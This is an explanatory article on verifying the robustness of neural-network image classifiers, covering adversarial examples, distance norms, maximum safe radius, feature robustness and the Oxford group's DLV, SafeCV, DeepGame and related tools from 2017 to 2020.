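# Safety verification and maximum safe radius computation for image classifiers: the Oxford methods of 2017–2020

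## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the Oxford methods

Safety verification of an image classifier means trying to prove that no small change to a given picture can alter the label the classifier gives it. These classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers fitted to example pictures. In 2013 researchers showed that such a network can mislabel a picture after a change almost too slight for a person to notice. Between 2017 and 2020 the computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska and her group at Oxford, with co-authors at Liverpool and elsewhere, published methods that search around one image for a change that alters the label, or try to prove that none exists within a stated distance.

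### Images as lists of numbers

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, becomes a list of 784 brightness values. A colour pixel needs three values, for red, green and blue, so in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) use "pixel" for a position in the picture and "dimension" for a single number in the list. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Image files store each dimension as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the Oxford papers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An image with n dimensions is then a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the distance between two images is the distance between their points.

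The network passes the list through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example network with two input values and all constants set to zero. For the input (0, 1), the first three weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The next three weighted sums are 3, −2 and 8, which the ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8. A layer's values for a particular image are called its activation. The last layer has one value per class. A function called softmax usually rescales these into confidences that add up to 1, and the class with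 the highest confidence is the label.

Each step in a neural network's computation is simple arithmetic, but networks are hard to verify because there are so many steps and because a small change in the input can switch a ReLU on or off and so change the sums in every later layer. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) analysed an MNIST network that is small by the standards of the field but has 600,810 parameters and 21,632 dimensions in its first hidden layer.

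### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly labelled image and looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign a wrong label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they used an approximate optimiser. It succeeded on every network they studied and for every sample image. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

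Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, Szegedy and colleagues found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel that made the network mislabel every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the images. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the space of images, which random sampling around a picture would hardly ever hit. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) finds that the problem affects most convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, and not just a few badly trained ones.

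The survey by Huang and colleagues defines an adversarial example as an image close to one that the network labels correctly, where a person would give both images the same label but the network gives them different ones. Wu and colleagues show a traffic sign that a network classifies as "go right or straight" and, after a slight change, as "go left or straight". A dirty lens could in principle cause the same error, so no adversary need be involved.

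Because a program cannot ask a person to label every altered image, the Oxford tools treat any image within a chosen distance of the original as one that a person would label the same way. Their proofs therefore depend on this assumption and on the choice of distance measure.

### Four ways to measure a change

Take a grey image of four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). Image A changes two of them and reads (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). Image B moves all four by 0.2 and reads (0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2). The four distances in common use, called norms, give these results:

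| Norm | What it measures | Original to A | Original to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.8 |
| L2 | Euclidean distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.04) = 0.4 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Image A is nearer by L0 and L1, while image B is nearer by L2 and L-infinity. A statement that an image is "safe up to 0.3" therefore has no meaning unless the norm is specified. The norms also permit very different kinds of changes. Within an L-infinity distance of 0.1, every pixel may change by up to 0.1. Within an L0 distance of 1, only one value may change, but it may go all the way from black to white.

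L0 counts the values that have changed. It is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling every change should double a norm, and the count stays the same. The survey by Huang and colleagues instead says that L0 violates the triangle inequality, but this is incorrect. Wherever two images differ, any third image must differ from at least one of them, so the number of differences between the two cannot exceed the sum of their differences from the third. For colour images, the count also depends on whether it covers pixels or dimensions, since changing one pixel can change three dimensions.

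### Robustness at a single image

Huang and colleagues regarded the lack of an exact specification as the main difficulty in verifying image classifiers. A sorting program must output the same items as its input, in order, and one can write that requirement in logic and prove that a program satisfies it. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "this picture shows a stop sign". The right label is the one a person would give, and the only record of human judgement is a finite set of labelled examples.

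The traditional statistical approach is to estimate the risk, which is the probability of a wrong label on an image drawn from the same source as the training images, or to average the distance to the nearest misclassification over many images. Huang and colleagues wanted to judge individual decisions instead, because a classifier with a low average error can still mislabel the one sign in front of a car after a very slight change to that sign. Their own MNIST network labels more than 99 per cent of digits correctly, but they could still change its label on most of the images they tried.

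The Oxford methods check a property called pointwise robustness. A network is robust at an image x, up to a distance d, if it gives every image within distance d of x the same label as x. Defining the property this way requires only an image, a distance, and the assumption that all images within that distance should have the same label, so there is no need to describe what a stop sign looks like. Most of the later tools estimate the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. The network is robust at that image up to any smaller distance.

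Pointwise robustness compares a network's outputs with each other rather than with the correct labels, so a network can be robustly wrong. One that classified every image as a stop sign would pass the test everywhere. Accuracy must therefore be measured separately. The radii for individual images can also be averaged over a test set, as Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) later did in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

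### Testing, verification and bounds

If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can go up by one grey level, go down by one, or stay the same, there are as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or roughly 10³⁷⁴. No one would see the changes, but there are too many images to run the network on all of them.

Testing an image classifier means running it on some of its possible inputs. An attack is a form of testing that searches for misclassified inputs, for instance by following the slope of the network's confidence. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can look at the altered image and check the label. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) object that heuristic attacks may find adversarial examples quickly, but that a failed attack does not show that none exists.

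*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen they examined. Earlier searches had missed adversarial examples that already existed.

Verification has to cover every image in the neighbourhood, using proof when there are too many images to check one by one. In *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Kwiatkowska describes the aim of the group's work as ruling out adversarial examples. The result can be a yes or no, or a pair of bounds on the maximum safe radius, each obtained by a different method.

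Suppose a network labels the four-pixel image above "cat" and image A "dog". Image A is then an adversarial example at L2 distance 0.5, so the maximum safe radius is at most 0.5. Any successful attack gives an upper bound in this way. If the network also labels image B "dog", the upper bound drops to 0.4. A lower bound requires a proof, for example that no image within 0.1 changes the label. The true radius then lies between 0.1 and 0.4. An anytime method keeps narrowing such an interval, and its user can stop it at any moment and keep the best bounds so far. In their survey, Huang and colleagues class four of the Oxford tools as methods whose bounds converge.

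Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier that is both sound and complete always determines correctly whether a property holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that even an ordinary attack becomes a complete method if it reports "safe" whenever it finds nothing, because a safe region contains no adversarial examples. It is still unsound, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist.

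Many verifiers give up completeness for speed but remain sound. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set. If the whole set is safe, so are the real outputs. If part of it is unsafe, the network may be able to produce an unsafe output, or the unsafe part may contain only points added by the enclosure. This method can't distinguish the two cases, so the verifier has to return what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know".

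The early Oxford papers do not always use "sound" and "complete" in this way. In 2016 Huang and colleagues called their analysis sound, and complete if the search steps are small enough that no change of label occurs undetected between them. But a search with steps that are too large can miss an adversarial example and wrongly report safety. Under the definitions above, that is a failure of soundness, so the analysis is sound only if the condition on step size holds.

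Soundness is also hard for outsiders to check, because when a difficult case has no known adversarial example, they can't tell whether a verdict of "safe" is correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. Declaring one of these cases safe shows that a verifier is unsound.

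### The tools, 2017 to 2020

Kwiatkowska co-wrote all six main papers, and Xiaowei Huang co-wrote five. Min Wu, Wenjie Ruan, Matthew Wicker, Sen Wang, Youcheng Sun and Daniel Kroening each co-wrote at least one. Most of the papers appeared as preprints about a year before formal publication, so their dates vary between citations.

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) was the first of these methods, released as a preprint in 2016 and presented at a verification conference in 2017. It reduces the neighbourhood of an image to a finite set of points and searches them exhaustively. The search starts at the input or a hidden layer and works towards the output using a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Kwiatkowska considers DLV the first practical automated method for verifying this kind of safety.

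SafeCV (preprint 2017, published 2018) removed the need for access to the network's internals. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) used a standard image-processing algorithm to find the visually prominent parts of a picture and searched for adversarial examples there. They framed the search as a game in which one player chooses a part of the picture and the other chooses the pixels to alter. In practice, SafeCV is a testing tool that gives upper bounds on the maximum safe radius. They also gave conditions under which a search that finds no adversarial example would prove that none exists. These conditions depend on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. Every later tool in the series also relies on Lipschitz constants.

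DeepGO (2018) computes the lowest and highest values that a network output can reach over a given set of input images, to within a chosen error. Verifying the safety of a label is a special case of this computation. DeepGO also handles layer types, such as sigmoid and softmax, that constraint-based verifiers of the time could not.

L0-TRE (preprint 2018, published 2019) estimates how many pixels must change before an image's label changes. Ruan and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds for a whole batch of images at once on a graphics processor and average the results over a test set. The survey lists the tool as DeepTRE.

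DeepGame appeared as a preprint in July 2018 and in a journal in 2020. It reuses SafeCV's game and adds algorithms that raise a lower bound while the older search lowers the upper bound. Wu and colleagues also let the first player play against the second, which measures how robust an image's most resistant feature is. Their guarantees cover L1, L2 and L-infinity but not L0, the distance that L0-TRE was built for.

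The last paper, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), published at a computer vision conference in 2020, extends the game to video. The method alters the optical flow, which is the apparent motion of each pixel from one frame to the next, and measures the safe radius in terms of that motion. It applies to networks that combine convolutional layers, which process individual frames, with recurrent layers, which carry information from frame to frame.

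## Choosing the region, the distance and the features

The user of one of these tools supplies an image and a network, and must also choose how to measure distance, how far to search, which wrong labels count, which changes to allow and, for some tools, how to divide the image into features. Huang and colleagues leave the region, the norm and the manipulations to the user because the right choice depends on what the classifier is for. Whether a network is safe at a given image can depend on these choices.

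### Distance and search limit

Wicker and colleagues say that the distance between two images should ideally match how alike they look to a person, but that in practice everyone uses the L-norms. L0 suits cases where a few pixels change completely, such as a speck of mud or drop of water on a traffic sign, an example from Wu's *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020). L-infinity suits slight changes everywhere, such as sensor noise or a small shift in brightness. L1 and L2 limit the total amount of change, whether it is concentrated or spread out.

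A badly chosen norm can hide a failure. Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network of the Nexar challenge, a contest in recognising traffic lights from dashboard cameras. Changing one pixel made the network label a red light green with 90 per cent confidence. This is the smallest possible change in L0, but its L-infinity size can be close to 1 because the experiments push each altered value to the top or bottom of its range. A verifier that covers L-infinity distances up to 0.1 would not check that image, and could correctly report that the network is safe within that distance.

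An L0 distance for colour images also needs a unit, because it can be measured in pixels or in dimensions, and each pixel has three dimensions, one per colour channel. Wicker and colleagues reported their own results in dimensions but compared them with a rival attack whose published average, 5.8, was in pixels. They could only place the rival's average between 5.8 and 17.4 dimensions.

The norm also determines which guarantees are available. Wu and colleagues prove error bounds that hold for any distance metric. They suggest adapting the method to measures of visual similarity such as SSIM, but their experiments use only L-norms.

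The search limit, d, is the largest distance at which the tool looks for adversarial examples. If d is too small, the tool may report only that the radius is larger than d. If d is too large, the search takes longer and the region may include pictures that a person would label differently. Wu and colleagues report that their feature searches always finish within minutes when d is small, but can take hours on large features when d is larger. A suitable L2 limit also depends on the size of the picture, because changing every dimension by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 for an MNIST digit and 38.8 for a colour picture with 150,528 dimensions.

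### Which errors and which changes count

A network has untargeted safety at an image if no image within distance d of it gets any other label. It has targeted safety for a wrong label c if no image within d gets the label c. Targeted safety is useful when one confusion matters far more than the rest, such as reading a red light as green. A targeted test counts only the adversarial examples labelled c, so the targeted radius is never smaller than the untargeted one. A user who checks a single wrong label can therefore get a large radius even though an image with a different wrong label lies much closer.

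Wicker and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted tests on 1,000 Nexar images. In the untargeted test, changing an average of 4.85 dimensions altered the label. In the targeted test, they changed the label to green for all 500 images that the network had not already labelled green, with an average L0 distance of 3.23. The targeted average can be lower than the untargeted one because the two cover different sets of images and both are averages of upper bounds.

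The manipulations determine which images the tool can reach. Huang and colleagues want them to represent things like scratches, weather and bad camera angles, but the ones their tool selects automatically are simpler. Each raises or lowers some chosen dimensions by a fixed amount. Wu and colleagues use similar manipulations, the smallest of which changes one dimension by one step of size tau.

Small pixel changes within a small distance of the original image are a poor model of camera movement. Shifting a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels along its edges from black to white, which is an L-infinity change of 1, the largest possible. A person would still read the same digit, but the shifted image lies outside every region a verifier would normally search. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries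 over to large changes that keep the label.

### The maximum safe radius

Write N(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, and ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between two images in the chosen norm. For a wrong label c, Wu and colleagues define the maximum safe radius as

MSR(x) = min { ‖x − x′‖ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ d and N(x′) = c }

The radius is the smallest distance from x to any image within d that the network labels c. For untargeted safety, the condition on the label becomes N(x′) ≠ N(x).

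If the network labels no image within d as c, Wu and colleagues set the radius to d + ε, where ε is any positive number, to mean "greater than d". The added ε distinguishes this case from the one where the nearest adversarial example lies at exactly d. For example, if the nearest adversarial example is at L2 distance 0.4, the answer is "greater than 0.3" when d = 0.3, and 0.4 when d is 0.4 or larger.

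The formula does not depend on what a person would see, so human judgement enters the problem only through the choice of d and the norm.

### Feature robustness

The maximum safe radius allows changes anywhere in the picture. Wu points out that drivers reading a traffic sign ignore the pixels around it, and argues that a network should recognise a sign even with a laughing emoji stuck on it, let alone with one in the background. In her experiments, some well-trained networks gave background pixels more weight than the object in the middle. Finding such cases requires measuring how much each part of a picture can change before the network classifies it differently.

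That requires a partition. Each feature is a set of dimensions, every dimension of the image belongs to some feature, and no dimension belongs to two. Feature robustness then asks how much change the most resistant feature can take. Wu and colleagues define it as an alternation of a maximum and a minimum:

FR(x) = max over features of min over x′ of ( ‖x − x′‖ + FR(x′) )

The maximum selects the feature that is hardest to exploit. The minimum selects the change to that feature that gives the shortest total length. The changed image x′ may differ from x only in the feature's dimensions and must stay within d of the original image. The process repeats from x′ and adds up the lengths of the steps. It stops with FR = 0 when the network gives the wrong label. If changes to the chosen feature can't reach an adversarial example within d, that feature gets the value d + ε.

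A simpler version computes the maximum safe radius of each feature separately, allowing no changes to any other dimension, and takes the largest of these radii.

Feature robustness is never smaller than the maximum safe radius. In the simpler version, the changes allowed within one feature are a subset of those allowed in the whole image, so the shortest distance to an adversarial example can't be smaller within a feature. Every feature's radius, including the largest, is therefore at least that of the image. In the full version, the steps lead from the original image to some adversarial example. By the triangle inequality, their lengths add up to at least the direct distance between the two, which is at least the maximum safe radius. If the whole image counts as one feature, the two quantities are equal.

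Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat outdoors, using the simpler version and measuring distance by the number of changed pixels. The whole image has a maximum safe radius of 2. Its four features have radii of 3 (sky), 4 (trees), 3 (cat) and 5 (grass). The two pixels that change the label must lie in different features, because otherwise one feature would have a radius of 2.

What follows depends on the search limit d and on a budget, which is the number of pixels that someone may actually change:

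| Limit d | Budget | Feature robustness | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none set | greater than 4 | Changes to the grass alone cannot alter the label within the limit |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | Every feature is fragile: seven pixels are enough in any of them |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | Four pixels can alter the label, but not if all four are in the grass |

With d = 4, the search finds adversarial examples in the sky, the trees and the cat, but none in the grass. This result doesn't show whether changing more pixels in the grass would produce one. With d = 10, the search finds that the smallest adversarial change to the grass is five pixels. A budget of 7 is enough to produce an adversarial example in any feature. With a budget of 4, the image as a whole is still unsafe, since changing two pixels is enough, but there are no adversarial examples if the changes are confined to the grass. Wu and colleagues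 call adversarial examples "controllable" in this case.

The robustness of a feature protects a classifier only to the extent that attackers are restricted to changing that feature. An attacker who can change the whole image needs to change only two pixels, however robust the grass is. Feature robustness is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows which parts of the image the label depends on.

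Exact values are hard to compute for real images. Wu and colleagues took a picture of a ship from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and split it into ten features. After three rounds of search, they found that every feature is fragile above an L2 distance of 1.75 and that at least one is still robust at 0.48. In each of the three most influential features, changing a single dimension was enough to alter the label.

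### Three ways to divide an image

Feature robustness also depends on how the image is partitioned into features. In the simpler version, splitting a feature in two can never lower the result, since each half allows fewer changes than the whole. If each pixel is its own feature, one irrelevant pixel in a corner is enough to make feature robustness "greater than d". A feature robustness value therefore means little without its partition, and values from different partitions aren't comparable.

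Wu and colleagues show three ways to make the partition. One ranks pixels by saliency, which is how strongly the network's output reacts to a change in each pixel, and cuts the ranking into groups. This requires querying the network. Each group contains pixels of similar saliency and need not match an object, although in the ship picture the most salient groups resemble the ship's outline. Saliency groups show most directly what a particular network relies on, but two networks will usually divide the same picture differently, which makes the networks harder to compare.

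SIFT, a standard image-processing algorithm that predates these networks, finds keypoints, which are spots lighter or darker than their surroundings at several scales. It never queries the network, so the features are the same for every network, and it finds the same keypoints when an image is shifted, rotated or rescaled. Wicker and colleagues, who use keypoints to steer a search, consider SIFT a reasonable stand-in for human perception. But keypoints don't cover every pixel, so a further step has to assign the remaining pixels to complete the partition.

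A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring pixels with similar colours into patches called superpixels. This also needs no queries, and the patches cover the picture without gaps or overlaps. They follow colour edges, so one may be a piece of sky or half a wheel. Wu and colleagues use saliency and SIFT in their experiments, and include superpixels only as an illustration.

For the maximum safe radius in DeepGame, the partition affects only the order of the search, because changes may span several features. DLV depends more heavily on the partition. Huang and colleagues assume that features appear independently of one another, so that the tool can manipulate them one by one in any order. Splitting forty dimensions with two possible values each into four separate groups of ten reduces the number of combinations from about 1.1 trillion to 4,096. If the assumption is false, the search can miss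 the nearest adversarial example. In the cat picture, examining the four features separately would put the nearest one at three pixels, although there is one at two.

### The same-class assumption

A proof that the label never changes within d is reassuring only if the label should stay the same there. Huang and colleagues assume it should, because they suppose that a person could not tell the images in the region apart and conclude that all of them belong to one class. This conflates being indistinguishable with belonging to the same class, which is a much looser standard. A stop sign with a visible scratch, for example, is easy to tell from a clean one but is still a stop sign.

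*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at spotting the smallest adversarial changes, but spotted most changes once the L-infinity size reached 4/255 and over 80 per cent at 8/255. Requiring the change to be invisible would therefore keep d below about four grey levels. The proofs need only the weaker condition that the class stays the same.

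DLV also applies the assumption to hidden layers, where the region should contain activations that a human observer believes are close enough to deserve the same label. This is hard to make sense of, because nobody can look at 21,632 activation values and tell whether they still represent a seven.

Even the weaker condition can fail at distances that researchers treat as small. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR10 network at an L-infinity distance of 8/255 and showed people some of the images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10 per cent of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

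For L2, random changes are a poor test of whether a region contains only one class. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, studied colour pictures with 150,528 dimensions and estimated that people's answers are stable under random changes of L2 size up to 30. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08 per dimension. They then used networks to generate the changes and asked online workers to sort the resulting pictures into nine animal categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. Changes generated with an ordinary network hardly affected the answers. With a network trained to resist adversarial examples, about 90 per cent of the answers at size 30 no longer named the original animal. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar weakness in testing networks, where random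 noise hardly ever exposes errors.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives starker examples of the problem. In a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. In another, a change of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random changes of the same sizes are invisible. Any picture of a small object has this problem, because a small L2 change is enough to cover the object.

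A small L0 distance doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its label either. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They wrote a program to make such changes to 100 digits, and for 55 of them at least 70 per cent of the human judges agreed on a new label. The median successful change altered 25 pixels, about 3 per cent of the image. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, SafeCV's adversarial examples on MNIST changed 28 pixels on average. Changing most sets of 28 pixels would leave a digit readable, but a person has to check whether an adversarial example at that distance still shows the original digit.

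Even a network with a mathematically correct robustness proof can also fail by keeping its original label on a digit that has become a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST network with a proof of at least 87 per cent accuracy on the test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. A change of that size can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the black background from 0 to 0.4. They altered 100 digits within this limit, and the network kept the original label on 96 per cent of them but agreed with human judges on only 63 per cent. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with the judges on 12 per cent.

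A larger maximum safe radius is not always better. If an image of a 3 is 20 pixels away from an image of a 5, a radius of 40 around the 3 means the network classifies the 5 as a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to be robust to norm-bounded perturbations are more vulnerable to this kind of error than ordinary networks.

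The assumption matters more for lower bounds than for upper bounds. A person can look at the altered image behind an upper bound and reject it if it no longer shows the original object, but a lower bound covers a whole region, so there is no single image to inspect.

A better distance measure would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images of the same class are nearer than any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest known example. In practice the user has to set d by judgement, and a value that suits one image may be too large for another.

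## Searching a region layer by layer with a constraint solver

DLV, the first of the Oxford tools, verifies an image by searching for a counterexample. It tries a finite set of changes within a region the user chooses. If any of them alters the label, the image is unsafe. If none does, DLV repeats the search on the next layer's activation with finer steps, continuing to the output layer. Huang and colleagues say the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, but whether it can do so depends mainly on the step size.

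Some other verifiers give the whole network to a constraint solver at once. The amount of computation then grows quickly, because the solver may have to consider each ReLU both switched on and switched off. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ separate cases. DLV gives the solver only questions about neighbouring layers, and it runs the network to find the label of a particular image. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) adds that DLV's approach does not depend on a specific activation function.

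### Ladders

Huang and colleagues demonstrate DLV on a small network that classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. The network has three hidden layers of 20 units each. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is above 99 per cent. The point to verify is x = (3.59, 1.11), and the region is the square that extends 1.0 on either side of x along each axis.

A manipulation here raises each coordinate by a fixed step, lowers it by the same step, or leaves it alone. With two coordinates, there are 3² − 1 = 8 manipulations that change at least one of them. If the step is 1.0, they move x to the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its four sides. The network gives x and these eight points the same label.

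With smaller steps, DLV has to apply several manipulations in a row to reach the edge of the region. A ladder is a sequence of points that starts at the original point, moves from each point to the next by one manipulation, and stops when the next step would leave the region. Several manipulations are available at every point, so the ladders branch and form a tree. With a step of 0.5, the tree would reach 25 points of the square.

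The tree must be complete, meaning that it includes every allowed manipulation at every point. It must also cover the region, meaning that the boxes spanned by its manipulations together fill the region. Each box has the manipulation's start and end points at opposite corners. In the example, the four diagonal steps span four squares of side 1, which exactly fill the larger square. Huang and colleagues call the image safe with respect to the manipulations if the label is the same at every point of a complete and covering tree.

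By this definition x is safe in the input layer, even though the network gives part of the square the other label. None of the nine points falls in that part.

### When checking the end points is enough

Two theorems connect the points on the ladders with the whole region. By Theorem 1, if every point in the region has the same label, the image is safe with respect to any set of manipulations, because the ladders visit only points in the region. Theorem 2 is the useful converse. If the image is safe with respect to a set of minimal manipulations, the whole region is safe.

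A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two finer ones that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. For example, a step between two points labelled "above" is not minimal if a finer step inside its box leads to a point labelled "below", because checking only the two ends would miss the change. A step from "above" to "below" can be minimal, because the change is visible at its ends. In the two-dimensional example, the steps of 1.0 are too coarse to be minimal, so Theorem 2 does not apply and the wrong verdict does not contradict it.

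If both ends of a step have the same label, calling the step minimal means that the label never changes inside its box. The boxes cover the region, so proving the theorem's condition, that every step is minimal, would nearly prove the region safe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and that even checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network.

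### Finer steps in the next layer

DLV makes its steps finer from one layer to the next as a substitute for minimal steps. It first needs a region in the new layer that is large enough to cover the previous layer's region when DLV maps it back. DLV writes this condition as a formula for Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, and gradually enlarges the new region until the formula holds.

DLV then needs manipulations for the new layer. A step in the previous layer changes the activation in the new layer from one list of values to another. The step is refinable if some chain of the new layer's manipulations leads from the first list to the second. The chain may pass through points in between, so DLV can check points that the coarser step skipped. DLV gives Z3 a formula stating that such a chain, of at most h steps, exists for every activation in the previous region and every manipulation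 of that activation. It adjusts h and the step sizes until the formula holds.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives a simplified version that replaces the solver at this step with arithmetic. For example, if a hidden unit has two inputs with weights of 2 and −0.6, and the previous layer uses steps of 0.5, then one step in the first input changes the unit's sum by 1.0 and one step in the second changes it by 0.3. The unit's own step is the larger change multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, so a fraction of 0.5 gives a step of 0.5. This version also explores one unit at a time, so a layer of k units has 2k branches, whereas a search in all directions grows exponentially with k.

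Theorem 3 states that if every manipulation in one layer is refinable in the next, safety with respect to the later layer's manipulations implies safety with respect to the earlier layer's. A search in the later layer can therefore find everything that a search in the earlier layer could find, and sometimes more. But the theorem carries back only the weak kind of safety, which concerns the points on the ladders. We can conclude that a whole region around the image is safe only if the manipulations are minimal in at least one layer, so that Theorem 2 applies there. The covering condition on the regions then carries the result back to the input.

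In the two-dimensional example, DLV moves on to the first hidden layer, selects two of its 20 units and lets their values vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. When DLV maps the new points back to the plane, one of them has the other label, so it correctly reports that x is unsafe. If this search had also missed the change of label, DLV would have searched the later layers, and if those searches had missed it too, it would have reported x as safe.

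### From an activation back to an image

A point in a hidden layer is a list of activation values, so DLV has to find an image that produces it. It works backwards one layer at a time, searching the earlier layer's region for values that produce those already fixed in the later layer. It uses Z3 for ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions, and applies the inverse function directly for sigmoids. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small block, so many different blocks give the same output. For these layers, DLV keeps the original image's values for the rest of the block and replaces only the largest.

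Several images may produce the same activation, and any of them will do because the later layers compute the label from the activation alone. Often no image produces the activation. In the MNIST network that Huang and colleagues tested, 784 pixel values determine all 21,632 values in the first hidden layer, so nearly all combinations of those hidden values correspond to no image. When Z3 finds no solution, DLV discards the point. Liu and colleagues describe the whole test as a forward check for a wrong label followed by a backward check for an image within the region.

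### Selecting dimensions and features

The full method is far too slow for an image network, so DLV searches only some dimensions of each layer. In the first layer it examines, it selects the dimensions whose activation values are furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues reason that these carry the most explicit information about the picture, so changing them is more likely to change the label. Selecting dimensions by their derivatives worked less well in their experiments. For each selected dimension, DLV then looks at the units in the next layer that depend on it and selects the one with the most extreme value.

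DLV then searches the selected dimensions one feature at a time. For MNIST, 150 dimensions that can each go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same have more than 10⁷¹ combinations. Searching them as 30 separate features of five dimensions each reduces the total to about 7,300.

A single-path search goes through the features in a fixed order, starting with the most prominent. A multi-path search tries many different orders, using Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method, to choose among them. The multi-path search takes longer but can find adversarial examples closer to the original image.

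The user chooses the starting layer, the maximum number of dimensions, the step size and number of steps, the number of dimensions per feature, the type of search, and the precision for the refinement between layers. Huang's published code reads these settings from a configuration file. It needs Python 2.7 and an old version of Keras, the library Huang and colleagues used to build their networks.

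### Results on image networks

Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a MacBook Pro with a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory. The MNIST network has 12 layers, two of them convolutional, and took half an hour to train. They started the search in the first hidden layer, with up to 150 of its 21,632 dimensions (0.7 per cent). For most images DLV found a change of label within 100 dimensional changes, and for some it needed fewer than 30. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes. When they limited the search to 40 dimensions, DLV reached the output layer and reported safety in every layer from the first hidden one onwards.

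The CIFAR-10 network has 1,250,858 parameters and took more than 12 hours to train. In one series of pictures, the label stayed the same when the search covered up to 125 dimensions in the first hidden layer, but with 145 the network classified the picture as a truck. In the main experiment, which searched up to 500 dimensions, finding an adversarial example took from a few seconds to 20 minutes. A person could see the alterations in these pictures.

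Huang and colleagues tested DLV's multi-path search on a German collection of traffic sign images in 43 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In about 20 minutes, DLV altered a stop sign that the network had classified correctly with confidence 1.0 so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30 with confidence 0.79. Changing a speed limit of 80 to one of 30 took seconds, and the network's confidence in the wrong label was 0.99. DLV also easily changed "go right" to "go straight".

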